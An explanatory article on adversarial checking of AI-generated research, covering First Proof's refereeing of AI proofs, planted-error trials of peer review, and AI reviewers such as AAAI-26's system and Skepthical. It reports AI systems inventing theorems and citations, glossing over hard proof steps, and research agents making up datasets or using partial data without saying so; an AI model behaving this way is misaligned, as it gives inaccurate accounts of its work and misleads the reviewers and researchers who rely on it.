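# Adversarial checking of AI-generated scientific and factual claims: peer review, red teams and adversarial collaborations

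## What is checked and how a checker is scored

Adversarial checking gives someone other than the author the job of finding what is wrong with a piece of work. Science has long relied on a mild form of it, peer review. Such checking has become more pressing because AI systems now produce papers, proofs and factual answers faster than people can check them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released AI-generated results on 372 open problems in mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and 14 others had needed repairs. They consider this normal for frontier mathematics.

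Most of these systems are large language models, programs trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word, then trained further to act as assistants. They produce false statements by the same process as true ones, so readers often can't tell them apart by the wording.

First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions are still unpublished, gave ten problems to four systems. In the spring of 2026, one system, which a UCLA team had built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, answered a probability question with a proof that relied on a "comparison theorem", presented as a consequence of published papers. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cited papers do not seem to contain the theorem and that the referees constructed an explicit counterexample to it. All three referees recommended rejection.

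This is a confident error, meaning a false claim stated without any sign of doubt. (A claim is a single statement that can be right or wrong, such as a theorem, a measured result, a citation or a fact in an answer.) Referees in the same project repeatedly found a related problem, which was that the AI systems worked through routine steps in meticulous detail but hurried past the hardest ones, sometimes by appealing to "standard arguments". A reader who sampled a few easy passages would have been reassured.

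### What makes a check institutional, and what makes it adversarial

Authors who check their own work carefully can still miss errors that others catch. In a Chinese newspaper interview, *AI催生生物医学科研危机？* (林, 2026), Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, described using a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal. Topaz knew that chatbots invent references and checked every citation, but the journal's editor queried one that turned out to be the chatbot's fabrication. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company at first thought its model's answer to one problem was likely correct, but changed its mind after the organisers and other mathematicians commented.

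Unlike Topaz's own check, the editor's query was part of a procedure. A check is institutional when it has rules about what counts as a fault, assigned roles for checking and deciding, records that others can inspect, and consequences. First Proof has most of these. Editors replaced the names of the AI systems with random animal names, two or three expert referees graded each solution, and the project published the reports along with the systems' logs. In a later round, First Proof (2026) added a consequence by giving bad answers negative scores, so that a system would score higher with no answer than with a wrong one.

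Scientific publishers have been quickly writing rules of this kind. According to 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), a Chinese news report, the preprint server arXiv announced in May 2026 that it would bar all of a paper's authors for a year if the paper contained conclusive evidence that they had not checked a language model's output. Such evidence includes invented references and chatbot remarks left in the text. The machine-learning conference ICLR, in its response to AI-generated papers for 2026, uses detection software to pick out suspicious papers but rejects one only if a senior human reviewer finds concrete evidence of a violation.

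An interview can expose an author who does not understand a paper, but it does not establish that the paper is correct. Nihar Shah, an editor of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, offered interviews to the people who wrote ten papers that were about to be rejected without review. According to 机器之心, seven met Shah, and three could not answer basic questions about their own papers. Only one answered everything, and that paper had a major error in one of its main conclusions. The exercise took Shah 20 to 25 hours for eight papers.

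A check is adversarial when the checker succeeds by finding faults. In many checks, the checker can finish the job just as well by approving. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) describes a small case in which a challenge changed a model's answer. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, asked to check a proof in a 1992 economics paper, called its logic "mathematically sound". The proof did not account for sequences that never converge even though their successive steps shrink to zero. When the tester raised that possibility, the model conceded and produced a correct example, sin(√t). This is weak evidence for adversarial checking in general, because the challenge nearly gave the answer away, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found the error from the first request alone.

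Three institutions come up throughout the debate:

- **Peer review** is the usual gate to publication in science. An editor sends a manuscript to experts in its field, who report on its faults and merits, and the editor then decides whether to publish. Referees are expected to be critical, but a favourable report completes the task as well as a damning one.
- **A red team** is a group whose job is to find what is wrong with a piece of work or a plan, as an enemy or a competitor would. The term comes from military exercises, and AI companies now use red teams to attack their own models before release.
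- **An adversarial collaboration** is a joint study by researchers who disagree. They settle the test, and what each possible result would mean, before anyone sees the data, which makes it harder for the losing side to explain the result away.

### The arithmetic of detection

The detection rate (also called recall) is the share of real errors that a checker finds, and the miss rate is the share it does not find. A false positive is a correct claim that the checker flags as an error, and the false positive rate is the share of correct claims that it flags. Precision is the share of the checker's flags that point to real errors.

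Suppose a body of work contains 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrong, and a checker has a detection rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 10%.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Correct claims | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

The checker flags 130 claims, of which 35 are wrong and 95 are correct, so its precision is 35/130, or 27%. Of the 870 claims it passes, 15 are wrong. The check therefore cuts the error rate among accepted claims from 5% to 1.7%, but someone has to look into the 130 flags.

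In general, if a share *p* of the claims is wrong, the detection rate is *d* and the false positive rate is *f*, then:

precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

share of passed claims that are wrong = *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

Both results depend on *p*, which is a property of the material, not the checker. If the same checker reviews 1,000 claims of which 200 are wrong, its precision rises to 64%, and 7.7% of the claims it passes are false. If only five of the 1,000 are wrong, its precision falls to about 3%. A precision figure from one set of papers therefore does not apply to another set with a different share of errors.

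This problem matters in practice when errors are rare. Topaz later led a search for fabricated references in about 2.5 million biomedical papers, which contained 125 million references, and told 林 that false alarms were the hardest technical difficulty. The rate of fabrication was highest in early 2026, when the team found 56.9 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. Even if that rate had held throughout, the whole collection would contain roughly 14,000 fabricated references, while a program that wrongly flagged one genuine reference in a thousand would raise about 125,000 false alarms. The team added further layers of checking, including independent human reviewers.

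Being strict about what counts as an error can also lower the count. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same archive of biomedical papers but measured the overall rise in untraceable references instead of judging each reference. They estimated that in August 2025 the share of untraceable references was 0.27 percentage points higher than before language models came into use. At about 50 references a paper, that is about 1,400 extra untraceable references per 10,000 papers, more than twenty times the rate Topaz's team reported. The definitions differ, so the figures are not directly comparable, but part of the gap may be fabrications that the stricter procedure missed.

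To measure a detection rate, a tester has to know where the errors are, and one way to ensure this is to plant them. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, so the 70% in the example above is plausible. This kind of test doesn't measure precision, however, because the original papers may have faults of their own, as they did in this study. The system made 512 comments in all, and Litvak could not tell how many of those that didn't identify planted errors were correct.

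A checker's score also depends on what counts as finding an error. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports a test on 200 papers in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra located 77.4% of the known issues but got only 42.0% exactly right.

False positives can have mundane causes, such as errors in extracting text from a PDF. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, describe an objection to a proof in quantum information because the proof seemed to have a condition backwards. The condition concerned the probability of failure, which the manuscript marked with a bar over a symbol. The extraction software had dropped the bar, so the formula appeared to refer to the probability of success. The objection was sound only for the altered formula, and the auditors withdrew it.

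The same audit shows that a checker needs more verdicts than "right" and "wrong". Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between confirmed errors, gaps (necessary steps without enough justification), compressed passages that a reader could fill in without changing the claim, and checks that did not go deep enough to support any judgement. A simple score would count those shallow checks as passes.

### Errors in the text, errors behind it, and omissions

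A reader can find some errors from the text alone, such as the failed step in the economics proof. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker to look for such errors in 2,500 published AI papers, and the checker flagged an average of 4.66 per paper. Of these, 54.0% were in formulas and 31.4% in wording, with the rest in tables, figures and cross-references. The paper treats its count as a conservative lower estimate because the checker may have missed some errors, but the count is an underestimate only if the missed errors outnumber the false positives.

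Other errors are visible only in the data, code or sources behind the text. An invented reference can look normal until someone searches for it, which helps to explain why, by Zhao and colleagues' estimate, 78.8% of non-existent citations get past arXiv's moderators. The false theorem in the probability proof was harder to catch, because the cited papers were real and a checker had to open them to see that they did not support it.

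Experiments raise the same difficulty. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two AI systems that carry out whole research projects. Both sometimes made up datasets or used only part of the data provided, without saying so in the finished paper. The researchers then asked a language model to judge whether a project had methodological faults of several kinds. It was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is close to guessing, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code.

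This limit comes at least as much from what the checker receives as from its skill. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) warned that AI reviewers could not tell if every reported ablation study (an experiment that removes one component at a time) were made up, because they read only the manuscript. Reviewers with more access do better. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), several scientists who graded AI reviews singled out problems the AI had found by examining a paper's code.

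A paper can omit something important without saying anything false, so a checker has to know what should be there to notice the omission. Litvak planted some omissions by deleting a statistical transformation that one paper's method required and the sentence in another that explained how its main measure was calculated. All seven planted errors that no system caught were omissions. In First Proof, one AI solution closely followed a recent paper by the mathematician Richard Schwartz, down to the labels, without citing it. A referee who objected was evidently Schwartz himself. Omissions are also hard to score because every paper leaves out a great deal, and a checker that flagged all of it would have a high detection rate but very poor precision.

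### Where to put the trust

Some people would rely on human experts, who know what a sound paper in their field should contain and can be held accountable for their judgement. Others favour AI reviewers, language models that can check a paper or an answer for faults faster and more cheaply than any human, though they may share the mistakes of the AI that wrote it. One argument for organised opponents, such as red teams, is that people look harder for faults when their success depends on finding them. Supporters of adversarial collaboration want the disputants to agree on a test whose result both sides must accept. Others want evidence that a machine can check, such as a proof in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formally written argument, although people must still confirm that the formal statement matches what the author meant. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated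 Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, doubt that current methods are enough for the hardest claims, because the errors that survive in AI-generated research will be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

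## Human expert review and the errors it misses

The case for making human experts the main check is that they know things that are not in the manuscript. A specialist knows which results the field has proved, which are still open, and where a given kind of argument usually gets hard. They can therefore notice a missing step in a passage that reads smoothly, or doubt a "known" theorem because they have never seen anyone prove it. They can also judge whether a correct result matters, which a search for errors cannot determine.

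Mathematics is a good field for testing expert review, because mathematicians usually come to agree on whether a proof is right. First Proof, a project that sets AI systems unpublished research problems, has released unusually detailed records of how experts reviewed AI-written proofs.

### First Proof's move from open discussion to refereeing

First Proof began informally in February 2026, when the organisers posted ten research questions with encrypted answers and gave anyone interested a week to try AI systems on them. *First Proof* (2026), the paper that launched this batch, set no formal grading scheme. Participants ran their own systems and discussed the results in an online forum.

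The entries were hard to vet because nobody was assigned to judge them, so a proof counted as correct if the discussion happened to reach a consensus. The organisers also could not verify how much of a solution came from a machine. OpenAI passed answers back and forth between its model and ChatGPT for verification and formatting. For some problems its staff chose the best of a few attempts, so their judgement may have contributed to a correct proof. The company acknowledged that this process was not a properly controlled evaluation.

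For the second batch, in June 2026, Abouzaid and colleagues ran the AI systems themselves and recruited referees. Mathematicians contributed problems they had solved but not published, with proofs of at most eight pages, and another expert refereed each human proof. The contributors also tried the problems on several leading models. They dropped one problem because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and another because a model found a reference that nearly settled it. None of these models solved any of the remaining ten problems.

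The organisers then gave four systems up to 24 hours to answer all ten, with no human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were harnesses, software that calls a model many times and combines or checks its work. One harness lost an answer to a technical failure, which left 39 solutions.

Thirty referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard to grade them. Working double-blind, they put each solution in one of four categories: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. To separate minor from major revisions, the editors asked whether the referee would trust a competent mathematician to repair the fault without anyone reviewing the repair. The editors then turned the reports into a single verdict per solution:

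| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 |

The first two categories counted as a pass, so 17 of the 39 solutions passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. (Momus's developers reported that technical faults had corrupted its run.) A pass meant that the mathematics was sound or nearly so, because the editors had told referees not to place a correct and comprehensible solution below "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. A journal would have been stricter, and the referees agreed that one passing solution was too badly written to publish.

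### What the experts noticed

The referees' most useful objections drew on knowledge of the field. In a geometry problem set by the mathematician Larry Guth, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attributed a theorem to one of Guth's earlier papers. The theorem was essentially the result the problem required, and the paper does not contain it. All three referees recognized that the theorem was invented.

One problem asked whether a randomly driven equation can have more than one long-run equilibrium. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro offered what it called a complete proof, but it cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, meaning outside a set of measure zero. The whole difficulty of the problem lay in that difference. Abouzaid and colleagues remarked that a non-expert would find the error subtle.

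On the same problem, ProofCouncil produced a correct proof that took a different route from the human solution and gave a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated it essentially flawless. Both systems had presented their work as complete, but the referees could tell the wrong proof from the correct and original one.

The referees also recognised when a lemma presented as routine was too strong to be so. In the probability problem where one system relied on a false comparison theorem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro used a similar lemma and cited papers that do not contain it. The referees pointed out that even a slightly weaker version would yield a form of Csóka's conjecture, which is still open. A reader who did not know of the conjecture would have had less reason to question the lemma.

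ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to a problem about matroids (structures that generalise the idea of independence among vectors) was clearly written but had a gap, and all the referees rejected it. It explained easy material at length but covered the crucial step in one vague paragraph, which cited important works that had no bearing on the claim. The referees complained that solutions across the batch hurried through hard steps in a similar way.

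Even correct proofs had citation problems. The referees flagged missing or incorrect references in more than half of the 39 solutions, although the harnesses had tried to check them. In a computability problem, two correct solutions used ideas very close to published work by the mathematician Dan Turetsky and others without mentioning it. Such an omission hides how much of the argument is new, even though the proof is still correct, and only someone who knows the literature would notice it.

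The expert referees worked under good conditions. They could compare the AI answers with the contributors' own solutions, the answers ran to at most 12 pages, and the organisers gave each referee modest research funding. Nobody had planted errors, so the exercise cannot measure how often referees miss them. If all the referees of a solution overlooked the same fault, the solution would be counted as a pass.

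It also took a lot of expert time. Thirty people met for two days, which is 60 expert-days, or about a day and a half per solution. At that rate, the 372 results that OpenAI released in October 2026 would take roughly 570 expert-days to referee. Producing the proofs is far cheaper. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's attempts at all ten problems cost $117.

In the third batch, in October 2026, First Proof again brought in about 30 experts but changed the scoring. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. They scored correctness from −1 to 1, and a solution passed with a mean of at least 0.5. ProofCouncil solved nine problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, cautions against pooling the two batches because both the problems and the scoring changed. It also notes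 that a solution could pass with small, easily corrected errors.

The separate scores show that correct answers can still be hard to check. First Proof reported that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, and that a third of ProofCouncil's received negative average scores for exposition. Anthropic's Siege saved the referees some work by not submitting solutions to every problem. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege submitted nothing on five problems and solved three of the other five.

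### How far the referees agreed

The later paper *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) provides a rough measure of how often referees disagreed in the second batch. It used the batch as a source of proofs with settled verdicts for testing automatic checkers. It excluded the solutions of one error-prone system, evidently Momus, which would have left 29, and then kept only the 16 on which the referees agreed (13 flawed and three correct). By this count, the referees differed in some way on the other 13 of the 29 solutions, or 45%.

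Most of these differences were probably small. The editors had failed 13 of the 29 solutions, the same number as were agreed to be flawed. If these are the same 13, the referees split only over proofs that passed, for example over whether a sound argument needed minor corrections. The editors' summaries fit this reading, since none describes referees disagreeing over whether a proof should pass. For ProofCouncil's answer to the computability problem, one referee asked for minor revisions and another called the answer essentially flawless.

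The referees' longest debate was about ProofCouncil's answer to the matroid problem. The answer relied on a "fact" that ProofCouncil wrongly attributed to the literature. The referees thought the fact was probably true, spent a lot of time looking for a proof, and concluded that proving it would take substantial work. They then disagreed about whether to reject the answer or ask for major revisions, either of which would have kept it from passing.

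This agreement is somewhat less impressive than it would be if the referees had worked alone. They met in person and could ask each other mathematical questions, although the editors told them to make their own judgements.

### How many planted errors reviewers find

The medical journal *BMJ* has run the best-known trials in which researchers plant errors and count how many reviewers find. In 1998 Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn published one in *JAMA*. They put eight weaknesses into a paper and invited 420 *BMJ* reviewers to assess it. The 221 who replied commented on about two of the eight on average. The trial mainly tested whether reviewers do better when they don't know who the authors are or when they have to sign their reports. Neither changed the number of errors they found.

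*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) describes a larger trial with about 600 reviewers. The researchers disguised the origin of three published reports of randomised trials and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. Every reviewer received the first report. One group then attended a full-day workshop, another received a self-teaching package, and a third had no training. Reviewers received the second report two to three months after the training and the third report about six months after that.

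The averages for all reviewers come from the follow-up study, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*. Out of nine major errors, reviewers found:

| | Paper 1, before training | Paper 2 | Paper 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reviewers | 2.58 | 2.71 | 3.0 |
| Self-taught group | similar in all groups | 3.14 | 3.37 |
| Workshop group | similar in all groups | 2.96 | 3.18 |
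| No training | similar in all groups | 2.13 | 2.71 |

These averages amount to detection rates of 29%, 30% and 33%. Individual reviewers varied a great deal. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on failures of peer review, gives a mean of 2.58 errors for the first paper, with a standard deviation of 1.9.

Trained reviewers found about one more of the nine errors in the second paper than untrained reviewers did. By the third paper, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant after Schroter and colleagues adjusted for reviewers' starting scores and for multiple comparisons. A later review of ten studies by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, similarly concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

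The figures may slightly overstate reviewers' ability to find errors, because the weaker reviewers tended to drop out. Those who completed only the first review found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who continued.

Reviewers were best at spotting biased randomisation, a fault in the way a trial assigns people to treatments by chance. Any training on how to read a trial covers this fault. Schroter and colleagues warned editors that reviewers were particularly likely to miss major errors related to the study's context. Such errors may be harder to find because checking a study against a list of common design faults won't reveal them.

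The trial did not test specialists on their own subjects, so this finding may not contradict the argument that experts know the context best. Every reviewer received the same three papers, on topics chosen to be general enough for anyone in health care, such as medical records. First Proof, in contrast, found referees for each individual problem. The *BMJ* results are therefore better evidence about competent general reviewers than about the best available specialist. Many journals and conferences have to settle for reviewers whose expertise is somewhere in between.

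Several reviewers will find more errors than one, but fewer than their average detection rate suggests. If three reviewers each had a 30% chance of finding any given error, independently of one another, together they would find 66% of the errors. But some errors are much easier to find than others. If each reviewer instead had a 60% chance of finding each of three easy errors and a 15% chance of finding each of six hard ones, the average would still be 30%, but together they would find only 57%. They would catch nearly all the easy errors but fewer than 40% of the hard ones.

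### Whether reviewers stop once a paper is beyond saving

In a Times Higher Education letter, *Peer review not yet sunk*, a reviewer from one of the *BMJ* experiments, apparently the 1998 trial, objected to this way of counting. The reviewer recalled telling the journal that the paper had several fatal flaws and would probably never be publishable. The reviewer listed three and offered a fuller list on request, but the journal never asked for it. On this view, the low scores partly measure how many faults reviewers bothered to write down. Schroter and colleagues accepted that some of their own reviewers may have stopped once they had found enough to condemn a paper.

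Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers who recommended rejection identified more errors than those who did not. Over 60% of them identified the biased randomisation, compared with fewer than 40% of the rest. This suggests that early stopping was not the main reason for the low scores. If it had been, the reviewers who recommended rejection should have listed the fewest errors, because they could stop once they had found enough to reject the paper, while the others had no such reason to stop.

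This comparison does not rule out early stopping. Reviewers who find more faults are more likely to recommend rejection, so the two groups differed from the start, and those who rejected a paper may well have noticed faults they left out. Their true detection rate could be higher than the trial recorded. But early stopping can't explain why the reviewers who would have let the paper through listed so few faults, and those are the reviewers who let errors into print.

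The letter writer also complained that the *BMJ* treated reviewing as a technical search for errors rather than a matter of interpretation and judgement. The trial data allow a test of judgement too, because Schroter and colleagues considered rejection the right recommendation for papers this bad. The first paper had nine major errors, and 70% of the reviewers who stayed in the study recommended rejecting it, as did 58% of those who then dropped out. Reviewers were therefore much better at recognising that the paper should be rejected than at identifying its errors, but roughly a third still did not recommend rejection.

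Training made reviewers more likely to reject the second paper. Some 92% of the self-taught group and 84% of the workshop group rejected it, compared with 76% of reviewers without training. The trial included no sound paper for comparison, so it can't show whether training made reviewers better at telling flawed papers from sound ones or only more likely to reject any paper.

If a paper has nine fatal flaws and a reviewer finds three, an editor who only has to accept or reject it has enough to reject it. The six missed flaws matter when the author can fix the other three and resubmit, which an AI system can do within hours. A second reviewer would then see a paper with its most visible errors already removed.

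The errors reviewers find also depend on whether they like the result. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), describes an experiment by Emerson and colleagues with 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals. Each reviewer received one of two versions of a trial report that differed only in whether the treatment had worked. Reviewers found more errors in the version that reported no difference. They rated the methods higher in the positive version and were more likely to recommend it for publication. The methods were the same in both versions, so reviewers could have found some of the errors they missed in the positive one.

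### Two committees for the same paper

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS has tested whether a different set of reviewers would reach the same decision. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent 166 submissions to two independent committees, which disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them, or 26%. Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 submissions, and the committees disagreed on 23%.

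Those percentages sound fairly low because any committee would reject most submissions to a selective conference. If two committees each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would disagree on 37.5% of them (2 × 0.25 × 0.75). The real committees did only somewhat better. In both years, rerunning the process with other reviewers would have changed about half of the list of accepted papers.

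Much of this disagreement is about taste and importance, so the experiments do not give an error rate as the *BMJ* trials did. Two committees can agree that a paper is correct but differ over whether it is interesting. Cortes and Lawrence later compared the 2014 scores with the papers' citation counts and concluded that the process had been good at identifying weak papers but bad at identifying strong ones. This is more encouraging for error checking than the headline figures, since a check mainly has to stop bad work. It gives less support to the argument that experts should be the main check because they can judge significance.

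The First Proof referees seem to have agreed more closely, and their task probably explains much of that. They mainly judged whether a proof answered a set question, and did not have to rank it against thousands of other papers for a limited number of places.

### Invented references in accepted papers

NeurIPS reviewers have also missed errors that take no expertise to confirm. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-generated text, reported that it had scanned 4,841 papers accepted for the 2025 conference. It found about 100 invented references in just over 50 papers, about 1% of the total. Several reviewers had read each paper, and the conference had told them to flag invented references.

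The references looked real at a glance. Samar Ansari classified 100 of them and found that about two thirds were completely fabricated and most of the others mixed real details with false ones. A typical fabrication might have a plausible title, the names of researchers who work on the topic, and a link that leads nowhere or to a different paper, so a reviewer who recognises the names has little reason to look further.

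Workload is another likely reason. NeurIPS received more than 21,000 submissions in 2025, and a single paper can have dozens of references. Reviewers tend to spend their time on the method and results, and to open a cited paper only if the argument depends on it. In First Proof, the entire proof depended on the theorem falsely attributed to Guth, so all three referees had reason to question it. An invented reference in a list of related work usually doesn't support any particular claim. NeurIPS similarly said in its response that an incorrect reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's content.

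That is true of the results, but an invented reference is still a false claim about the literature, and it suggests that the authors left at least some of a language model's text unchecked. It is also among the easiest errors to catch. Anyone can search for a title without understanding the paper, so a journal or conference does not need its experts for this check.

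## AI reviewers and the errors they miss or invent

Much of the case for AI reviewers is that they will do dull work on every paper, such as searching for the title of each cited work. Human reviewers rarely have time to recalculate a paper's percentages, run its code or open all its references. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a scientist who graded AI reviews was impressed that one had compared a paper's equations with its code, which the scientist did not do regularly because it took too much time.

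AI reviews are also cheap. In Litvak's test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reviewed psychology papers for about 30 cents each, whereas refereeing one First Proof solution took about a day and a half of expert time.

Publishers have started to use AI reviewers. Litvak notes that the American Economic Association and the Econometric Society, which both publish leading economics journals, have announced a partnership that will add assessments from Refine.ink, a commercial AI reviewer, to the journals' submission process. The AI conference AAAI has already tried AI reviews on a much larger scale.

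### An AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how AAAI gave an AI review to all 22,977 papers that reached full review in the main track of its 2026 conference. The reviews took less than a day to generate and cost less than $1 per paper. They were clearly labeled, gave no score or recommendation, and did not replace any human reviewer.

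The system used OpenAI's GPT-5 and examined each paper in five stages: its story (whether the evidence supports the main claim), presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. The model could run Python code to check experiments and mathematics, and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, compared the draft with the paper to find unsupported criticisms, and revised it. Because the model misread equations and tables in PDF files, the organisers also gave it a text version with the mathematical notation written out.

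Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, in which they rated the AI and human reviews on nine criteria using a scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews had the better average on six criteria, and their largest lead, 0.67 points, was for identifying technical errors. On the other three, they were rated as more likely than human reviews to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points), contain technical errors of their own (0.22) and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

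Committee members saw AI and human reviews as complementary. About 47% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI reviews were poor at judging novelty and significance.

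The survey was voluntary, and authors returned only 575 questionnaires about the AI reviews. It also can't measure how often the AI missed errors, because respondents could not report errors they had missed themselves. Biswas and colleagues therefore planted 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. The full system found 63.9% of them, compared with 42.9% for a single request to review the paper. It did best on errors of correctness (76%) and worst on errors about significance (45%). The stage that checked significance had found 53% of the significance errors, so the system dropped some correct findings when it compiled the final review.

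### How a reviewer with tools works

When a language model reviews a paper, its report may describe checking a calculation that it never checked. One remedy is to make the checks compulsory and run some of them with ordinary software. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) describes Skepthical, a system that does this. Skepthical runs four modules on each paper in parallel and merges their findings into one review.

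The module for general issues looks for contradictions, unsupported claims and missing details. Two models from different companies, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, apply the same checklist, which includes looking for results that the text mentions but the paper never shows. A third company's model, GPT-5.1, merges the two reports. Another model reads the paper without a checklist to find broader problems and judge which ones matter most.

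The mathematics module works in five steps:

1. A model extracts the paper's central mathematical statements and plans a check for each.
2. A model from another company confirms that the code for each check matches what the paper says. It also compares any equation that the paper quotes without deriving with the standard form, because a derivation can be consistent and still start from a wrong equation.
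3. An algebra program tests the statements, partly by evaluating them at ten random points, and another program checks the units.
4. A model combines the results into a verdict of pass, fail or uncertain for each statement.
5. Another model compiles the verdicts into a report.

A number that a model misreads can look like an error in the paper, so the module for numbers has to guard against misreadings. Two models separately list the numerical statements to check, and each must quote at least eight consecutive words from the passage that contains the number. The system keeps only the statements on both lists. A third model then reads the quoted passage without seeing the extracted number and must report the same one. Python code does the arithmetic, such as adding up a table column or checking that percentages sum to 100. Finally, a model looks for inconsistencies that these checks can't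 catch, such as a quantity that has different values in distant parts of the paper.

The citations module picks out the most important statements that rely on other papers, one per 10,000 characters and ten at most. It downloads the cited papers from arXiv. A model then compares each statement with the cited paper, with instructions to use only that paper and not information from its training. It judges whether the paper supports the statement fully, weakly or partly, contradicts it, or is unrelated to it. A second pass adds up to three more statements that look suspicious.

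A typical 12-page paper takes about 24 minutes, and the average cost in the researchers' test was $2.41 per review.

### How many planted errors AI reviewers find

Zubeldia and colleagues tested Skepthical and 11 other systems on 15 astrophysics preprints and 15 machine-learning preprints, all newer than the models' training data. They made four copies of each paper, left one unchanged and planted four errors in each of the others: one in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one of a general kind. One astrophysics paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, which left 357 errors in all.

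Each type of error came in three levels of severity. Among the numerical errors, a subtle one changed the top of a range from 0.34 to 0.35 in the abstract but not in the body. A clear one changed a sample of about 290,000 galaxies to 29,000 in one place, and a blatant one changed 14 dwarf galaxies to 140. Among the citation errors, a subtle one changed a quoted figure from 14.3% to 16.5%, and a blatant one described a known upper limit on the energy of cosmic rays as a lower limit.

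A panel of three language models decided whether each review had found each error. One of the researchers independently made 132 of these decisions, all for the same paper, and agreed with the panel on 127. In the other five, the panel counted the error as found and the researcher did not, so the published detection rates may be slightly too high.

The table shows detection rates for six of the systems. The long instructions were Skepthical's own, compiled into a single prompt, and the short request was one sentence asking for a referee report. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could run programs and download papers during the test.

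| System | All errors, astrophysics | All errors, machine learning | Citation errors, astrophysics | Citation errors, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 61.3% | 81.1% | 18.2% | 57.8% |
| Claude Code, long instructions | 61.0% | 73.3% | 26.7% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.5, short request | 60.5% | 63.9% | 22.2% | 28.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short request | 36.7% | 43.9% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
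| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short request | 11.9% | 11.1% | 4.4% | 0.0% |

The choice of model made the biggest difference. Given the same short request, GPT-5.5 found about five times as many errors as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two small models trained for reviewing found less than 3% of the errors. Readers therefore learn little from the fact that an AI reviewed a paper unless they know which AI it was and what instructions it had.

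Tools helped only when the instructions led the model to use them. With the long instructions, Claude Code wrote and ran its own checking scripts on the astrophysics papers and found 91% of the numerical errors, more than any other system. With the short request, it had the same tools but wrote no scripts and found 42%.

The systems were weakest at catching citation errors. Even when a planted error reversed a cited paper's conclusion or attributed an unrelated topic to the paper, the ten stronger systems caught an average of only 24% of these errors in astrophysics. Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers but never did. Skepthical always downloads papers, but it most often missed errors because it had not selected the false statement for checking.

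In machine learning, GPT-5.5 did about as well as Skepthical on citations, even though GPT-5.5 didn't open any of the cited papers. Part of the reason is that anyone who knew the field could have spotted 14 of the 45 planted errors, compared with 4 of 45 in astrophysics. The models also seemed to have better recall of the machine-learning literature. This suggests that checking citations from memory will work worst on obscure literature, where readers are also least likely to notice an error.

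The systems sometimes caught subtle errors more often than clear ones. Among general errors in the machine-learning papers, they found 71% of the subtle ones, such as typos, and 45% of the clear ones, such as a mention of evidence that is not in the paper.

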